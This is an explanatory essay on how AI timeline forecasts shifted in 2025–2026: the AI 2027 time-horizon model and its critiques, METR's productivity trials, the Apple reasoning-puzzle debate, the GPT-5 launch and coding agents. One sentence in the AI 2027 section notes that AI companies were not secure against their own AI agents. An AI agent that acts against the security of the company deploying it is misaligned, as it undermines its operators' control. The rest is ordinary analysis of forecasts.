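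Interest in the Princeton essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone whom GPT-5 had nudged toward their view had possibly misunderstood it. The view is about how societies absorb technology, so one weak or strong model is little evidence either way. This makes the view hard to test, and they acknowledged that it could seem "almost tautological". However, according to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment significantly.

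In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for Asterisk. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Kokotajlo's side accepted that AI would be a normal technology until then, and that in 2029 it might still be failing at routine tasks. Both sides wanted outside audits of AI companies and a government able to notice if a company was secretly automating its AI research. They still disagreed about whether progress would accelerate sharply once AI could do that research.

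### The curve behind the date

The scenario came with several technical appendices, and critics concentrated on the one about dates. The simpler of its two models extends METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public model of early 2025 completed 80% of the time, and assumes this horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. Lifland and Jurkovic each guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, while Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

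The crucial assumption concerned the doublings. Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Lifland 45%, that each would take 10% less time than the last. The first would take 4.5 months, the second about 4, the third about 3.6, and so on. The effect is easy to calculate:

| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached, in working time | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
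| 10 | 1.6 months | 45 months (January 2029) | 29 months (September 2027) |
| 16 | 8 years | 72 months (April 2031) | 37 months (May 2028) |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 months (July 2036) | 43 months (November 2028) |

The dates are counted from April 2025. Ten doublings bring the horizon roughly to Jurkovic's threshold, and 16 bring it almost to Lifland's. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first threshold arrives 16 months sooner than it would with a constant doubling time, and the second almost three years sooner. The total time for *n* doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which can never exceed 45, so the horizon becomes infinite by the start of 2029, whatever it was in 2025. If each doubling took 5% less time rather than 10%, 16 doublings would take 50 months instead of 37. The full model also added time for making the coder fast and cheap, and subtracted time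 because AI would help with the research.

In June, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve always goes to infinity. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 *nanoseconds* instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The appendix also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

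Lifland and Jurkovic had given reasons for expecting the doublings to speed up. METR's measurements suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019. They also thought that people need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal replied that the recent speed-up rested on few data points and could be a one-time gain. In response to the second reason, titotal argued that models learn from examples, and that there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. To show how weakly the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's results. Both matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

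The authors preferred their second model, which estimates when AI will max out a benchmark of research tasks and then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. The appendix showed a curve fitted to the benchmark scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it and relied on dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that people usually discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The forecasters also disagreed about how long the gaps would take to cross. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explained why an AI that had mastered the benchmark might be very far from a superhuman coder. The company's forecasters thought that learning to work without ready-made tests would take about 18 months, while Lifland estimated 6 and Jurkovic 3.

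Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared a graph online that showed new models close to a steeply rising line, which Alexander had called the scenario's prediction. But Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasting model had not produced the line, and that he had meant it only as a rough illustration.

Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they did not give up the forecast. They replied that nobody had data on many of the things that would decide the date, so a forecaster had to estimate them or leave them out. They said that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even if that person was certain that the doublings would not speed up by themselves.

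Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* also distrusted the curve but defended using imperfect models, and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. The criticism shows that the simulations added little evidence to the forecasters' own judgment, because the result depended on numbers they had chosen by intuition, but it does not show that 2027 was a bad guess. Many readers had assumed that the simulations added substantial evidence, since the appendix was long and full of graphs.

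Lifland had already revised the models by then. His median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In one example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06x at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87x. Correcting the bug moved the model's median by about nine months.

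### Later dates, then earlier ones

Both men's estimates for AGI moved later during 2025 and then partly back:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

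In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The next month the AI Futures Project replaced its models with a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old ones, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before then.

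The Guardian covered the revised timeline under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar stories. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, complaining that several of the articles had treated 2027 as a confident prediction. Most had also compared the old most likely year with the output of the new model, which isn't a like-for-like comparison, and had attributed to Kokotajlo a result that the website calculated from Lifland's inputs. The group wrote to all the publications. Lifland said in the comments on the group's post that only one had answered, and that it denied any error.

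The newspapers correctly reported that the authors had postponed their forecasts but got the size of the change wrong. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not published their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently.

Three months later the estimates moved the other way, which drew much less press attention. By then the group was mainly forecasting the Automated Coder, a milestone somewhat easier to reach than the scenario's superhuman coder. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

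Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward partly because new measurements from METR led him to cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Another reason was that coding agents had become much more popular. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

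### The August 2026 update

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons, because nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means AI provides no speedup, so the method measures AI's contribution as uplift minus one and assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals.

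Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling every 5 months, and a required uplift of 20x. The doubling applies to uplift minus one, which starts at 1 and has to reach 19. Uplift is therefore 3x after 5 months, 5x after 10, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. It reaches 20x after about 21 months, in May 2028.

A clear advantage of the method is that its result depends little on the required uplift. Raising that to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on the starting value. Starting at 1.04x, a figure from METR's trials with programmers that Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible, gives a date of spring 2030. Starting at the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey gives September 2027.

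Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from methods based on uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admitted it might have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views. Lifland still added time for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he thought the later date had held up better. A third forecaster gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

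Overall, the group's estimates had moved slightly earlier since April. The group also specified that all of them assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, so milestones that come late because a government slowed the companies down will not count against the forecasts.

### How the scenario compared with events

The group also estimated in April 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it put the figure at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, events that take three months in the scenario take four in reality. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The group is grading its own work, and a single percentage does not distinguish late predictions from wrong ones.

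They judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very close to what happened. They also thought the story's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was about right. One index of model ability put the gap at about four months.

The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI companies and make acquiring computing power a high priority, but as far as the authors could tell, neither had happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would by then be able to protect itself against well-organized criminals and disloyal employees. Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

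AI 2027 made its largest error in predicting that the public would become much more concerned with AI. The survey chosen to measure this showed no change, though the authors suspected that they had picked a poor survey, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began.

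## Summer and autumn 2025: the evidence that doubters cited

During 2025, other forecasters besides Kokotajlo and Lifland also came to expect a longer wait. On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year, according to Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), an episode of a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Outside the industry, many people concluded that progress had stopped or that the products were useless. They cited a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, an Apple paper about puzzles, a report that 95% of company AI projects fail, and the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

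### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and had been on their project for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time.

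The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The outside experts METR asked were even further off, with the 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and the 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, it lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up by working on a project for years.

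Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well save time when someone starts a small new program or works on unfamiliar code, where most of these conditions are absent. People who quoted the 19% slowdown as a fact about programmers in general ignored this warning. Others dismissed the result because only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but participants with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

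The small sample is a better objection. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to nothing. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured speed is much more certain, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they thought they had made. Some of them said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster.

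METR (2025) later wrote that it had publicized the slowdown partly because the result was in some tension with its own time-horizon measurements. Differences in method may explain this. For time horizons, METR compares AI with people who are new to the code and scores the result automatically. In the trial, the AI had to help people who already knew the code, and the finished work had to satisfy other members of the project. In METR's preliminary evaluations, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to the same projects, but left out documentation and important tests.

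METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

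Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR called its data only very weak evidence about how much AI's help had grown. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complained that people were nonetheless posting that METR had found an 18% boost.

The second trial had problems because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI.

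This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their work and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the programmer withholds every task on which AI would help, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thought that its figures probably understated the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, put the speed-up at about 20% after adjusting for selection, using assumptions chosen to favor AI.

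The first trial remains good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected programmers who knew their code well, but by early 2026 it provided little evidence about the tools then in use. Its finding that programmers misjudge their own speed has held up better. METR still regards self-reported gains as unreliable, which is a reason to be wary of the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

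### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a month before METR published its first trial, a group at Apple questioned whether reasoning models such as o1 and its successors really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, because *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

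The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well within their length limit. In another experiment, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same size.

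Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating". He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and that a bright, patient seven-year-old can solve it with practice. If Claude and o3 could not, he thought the chance of such models reaching AGI was remote. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped junk.

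In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credited mostly to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. His strongest point concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

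Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi was weaker. He said that the models ran out of space to write the moves. An early version of his reply put the limit at six or seven disks, about where the models failed, but it wrongly assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. After correcting this, he found that they had room for about 12 disks, well beyond where they failed. He then argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

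In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. But they kept their main conclusion. With eight disks, they replied, the first wrong move usually came at around the 40th of 255, which is hard to blame on a lack of space. Two later experiments support them on this point:

- Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. It still began to fail at around eight disks.
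- *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports tests with up to eight disks in which no model's answer was cut off.

The critics were largely right about River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

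Lawsen had also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the training data. The objection is fair if the question is whether the models reason, but it hardly matters to an employer, since a person faced with 32,767 moves would also write a program.

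The best explanation of the failures distinguishes between making a plan and carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and told them which numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models still made mistakes when the list was long. Models that answered without reasoning first also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors.

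Sinha and colleagues used the formula LeCun had used in 2023 to argue that long answers are bound to fail, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, therefore lets the model do a job ten times as long. In their test, DeepSeek-R1, which Apple had also used, completed just over 100 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

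However, small errors adding up can't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude solved a little under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it should have solved over 60% of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Keeping track of a larger stack somehow made each move harder.

"The Illusion of Thinking" found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand. Later evidence has been less favorable to its suggestion of "fundamental barriers" to reasoning. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, maintained that the paper was "basically correct" and that language models were suspect on anything unfamiliar. Within weeks, reasoning models reached a gold-medal score on the new problems of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

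### The 95% failure rate

In August 2025 many news outlets repeated the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI projects fail. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Fortune (2025) described the research as 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 publicly announced AI projects. The report itself gives smaller numbers for the interviews and the survey: interviews with people at 52 organizations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences. Neither group was a random sample of companies.

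The 95% applies only to AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task, and not to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report says that 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully. If all three are shares of the same organizations, then out of every 100:

- 40 never looked into a custom tool;
- 40 looked into one but never tried it;
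- 15 tried one without success, or without success so far;
- 5 succeeded.

On this reading, a quarter of the companies that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. Wiblin reads the figures this way and calls the headline "100% wrong". The report's summary adds to the confusion, because it says in one place that 95% of *organizations* get no return and in another that only 5% of *pilots* produce large gains. Futuriom complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that the central chart does not explain the size of its samples or how they relate to each other, so nobody can be sure which reading is right.

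The standard for success was also high. According to the Marketing AI Institute, a project had to get past the pilot stage with measurable targets and show a financial return after six months. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week would count as a failure if the saving didn't appear in the accounts. Nearly 40% of organizations had deployed general chatbots, and Wiblin notes that staff at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used such tools for work. The report treated these tools as aids to individual productivity that did little for profits.

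A second article in Fortune (2025) said that the findings had alarmed investors, although earlier surveys with similar results had not. In 2023, for example, the consultancy Capgemini had found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Technology shares did fall that week, but Altman had also just told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. It is hard to say how much the findings or his remarks contributed.

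Skeptics cited the report as evidence that the technology didn't work, but its authors did not blame the quality of the models. They wrote that the difference between success and failure "seems to be determined by approach", as quoted in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*. They thought most tools failed because the tools did not remember feedback or adapt to how a company worked, and they recommended agents that could. Wiblin points out that the authors were developing or selling technology of this kind.

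*The GenAI Divide* can support the modest claim that in the first half of 2025, few of the companies its authors reached could point to a custom AI tool that had measurably raised profits. BCG's later *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value*, which covers more than 500 companies, is consistent with that. It found that only a minority were turning generative AI into measurable value, though BCG, like NANDA's researchers, has a solution to sell.

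### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Expectations were very high. In January Altman had written that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and at the launch he said using GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, a fault in the software that routes each question to a version of the model made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Many users also missed GPT-4o's friendlier manner, and OpenAI soon brought that model back for paying customers. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

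Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, shows no slowdown. 80,000 Hours reports that the best score at any given time rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. There are few data points from 2022 and 2023, so the apparent acceleration may be an illusion and progress may have been steady throughout. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3 four months earlier.

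GPT-5 could be on trend and still disappoint people because of the models they compared it with. OpenAI had released little between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so users noticed the whole improvement at once. Before GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so anyone who had kept up compared GPT-5 with a model only a few months old. The name had also led people to expect another jump like the last one. Aschenbrenner had encouraged this expectation by arguing that a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would happen again.

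AI was still improving, though some people took the launch as proof that it had stopped. But disappointed users had a point, and an index built from benchmarks is not enough to refute it. The podcaster Patel had observed that models were becoming "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but more useful only at the rate expected by people with long timelines.

### Why some experts expected a longer wait

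People who followed the field closely had better reasons for caution than the launch of GPT-5. One was that much of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. In January 2026 Wiblin, drawing on work by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimated that this accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to give every question ten minutes or a hundred. In some cases, an agent working on METR's longest tasks already cost about as much per hour as a programmer.

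Training models to reason also seemed to require a lot of computation. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every word, while one that learns by solving problems may write hundreds of pages before it receives any feedback, and then only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that the second kind of training might be a millionth as efficient in its use of computation. If so, companies had made one large gain because they started from almost nothing, and they would struggle to make another.

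This argument has held up poorly. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every four months in mid-2026, and by then Wiblin had concluded in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that extra thinking time had mattered less than people believed. He had allowed for this in January, noting that each method of improving models eventually brings smaller returns, but that companies had so far always found another.

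A second argument was that skill at verifiable tasks was not carrying over to messy ones. When developers trained earlier models to follow instructions, the models became more helpful at almost everything, including tasks outside the training, so many people expected the same from training on mathematics and code. The new models were much better at both but still could not reliably book a flight or organize an event. An employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his estimate, because it seemed to rule out one way progress could have been very fast.

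Later events supported the observation but not the delay that people inferred from it. Coding agents improved sharply at the end of 2025, which Wiblin attributes to Anthropic training its models specifically to work on their own. A company can therefore make up for the lack of carry-over by training on the tasks it cares about. This is much easier when a computer can check the result, so the argument is still a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do every kind of office work.

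Patel made the third argument, about what researchers call continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay from June 2025, he argued that employees are valuable mainly because they improve as they learn what their employer wants and remember what went wrong last time. A language model starts each session with the same abilities it had when its training ended. Users can write instructions for it, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one. A beginner couldn't play well just from reading the notes, however good they were.

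Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in October, when he told Patel that good agents were about a decade away. The argument has some support from METR's first trial, in which programmers said that AI lacked this sort of accumulated knowledge. Companies told NANDA's researchers much the same.

Patel's argument was partly wrong about what useful agents would require. According to Wiblin, there was no visible progress on continual learning before coding agents became good enough for programmers to hand them whole projects. Instead, the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step. Agents can also keep notes in files and reread them, which proved more useful than the saxophone comparison suggests.

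But a job that someone holds for years differs from a project that takes a day or two. Wiblin notes that someone who worked with the same code every day might need only a tenth as long as the newcomers whom METR times. An agent with a time horizon of 20 hours would then match about two hours of that person's work. Patel also gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

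## Winter 2025 to 2026: coding agents and a rapid change of opinion

Within two months of Karpathy's remark that good agents were about a decade away, many programmers, including Karpathy, had changed their minds. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on November 24, 2025. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers began telling people during December that agents were now really good. Wiblin's video on why experts expected a longer wait came out just after this, and he later said it might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

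### Handing over whole projects

Most of these programmers used Opus 4.5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets the model read a project's files, edit them, run the program, look at the error messages and try again. Claude Code had been available since early 2025, but most users had to follow its work closely and correct it. With Opus 4.5 they could describe what they wanted, leave, and have a fair chance of coming back to a working program. Wiblin mentions whole games and apps that Claude built over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programming website martinfowler.com, is by a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

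The models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step, and as Sinha and colleagues had pointed out, a small improvement in per-step accuracy has a large effect on long tasks. It can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a task of 100 steps takes a programmer four hours by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour. Suppose also that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, and that if it fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand.

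| Success at each step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed | Programmer's average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 4.5 hours |
| 99% | 37% | 3.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.4 hours |

The agent wastes the programmer's time at 98% but saves almost two-thirds of it at 99.9%, so steady progress can feel like a sudden change. Willison (2026) wrote in January that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had improved incrementally, but "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

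The calculation assumes that every failure is random, which is too simple. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that when a model has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Trying again helps with the middle third, but a person still has to do the tasks that the model never gets right.

### What Karpathy took back

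Karpathy's change of mind attracted the most attention because he had been so blunt. In October he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that people don't give agents the work of employees "because they just don't work". Fortune (2025) reported that the interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world". But Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, as Willison noticed at the time. He meant something like an employee or an intern, which would need to remember what people told it and operate a computer. He also called the early agents "extremely impressive" in the interview and said he used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day.

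He also had a narrower complaint about using the models for programming. He had just spent more than a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. The models kept misunderstanding the things he did in unusual ways. For example, they kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating eight chips during training with the standard one. He found them helpful for routine code and for Rust, a language he didn't know well, but "not net useful" for the rest of nanochat. Since AI research is largely writing new kinds of code, he took this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon speed up its own development.

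In December, Andrej Karpathy wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer", in a post reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted by Willison. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports his example, a video analysis program that an agent built in 30 minutes. He thought it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

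Karpathy thus took back his low opinion of agents as programmers. In these posts he did not take back his estimate that an agent able to replace an employee was about a decade away, or say that models had learned to remember what people teach them. He still saw many faults in the code. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He said the main benefit for him was being able to attempt more projects, rather than finishing them faster. The Decoder added in its headline that he had called agents "useless" three months earlier, which makes the reversal look larger than it was.

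### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had made numerical forecasts, so her change of mind is easier to check. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5.

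The forecast depended on which part of the past she extended. In a later essay, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, set out the alternatives:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. The faster trends implied figures above even her 80th percentile.

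Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting a bug. On March 5 Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

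She warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and for 14 of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 4 of the 19 in all six attempts, 10 in only some attempts, and 5 in none.

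Cotra also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a certain length. A team can divide a month of programming into parts, though it can't usefully divide the job of finding one bug. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on.

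In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to the January forecast that Cotra had given up on, and far below her guess in March. But METR had used a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have reached about 75 hours by November, so either the February estimate was too high or hours on the two sets of tasks are not equivalent. The November result therefore doesn't prove that she was wrong to revise her forecast, but it does show that revising it so far because of one noisy measurement was risky.

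### Ten other predictions

In January Cotra had also chosen two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier one by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of completing the harder one. She scored them on August 13, leaving much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
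|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
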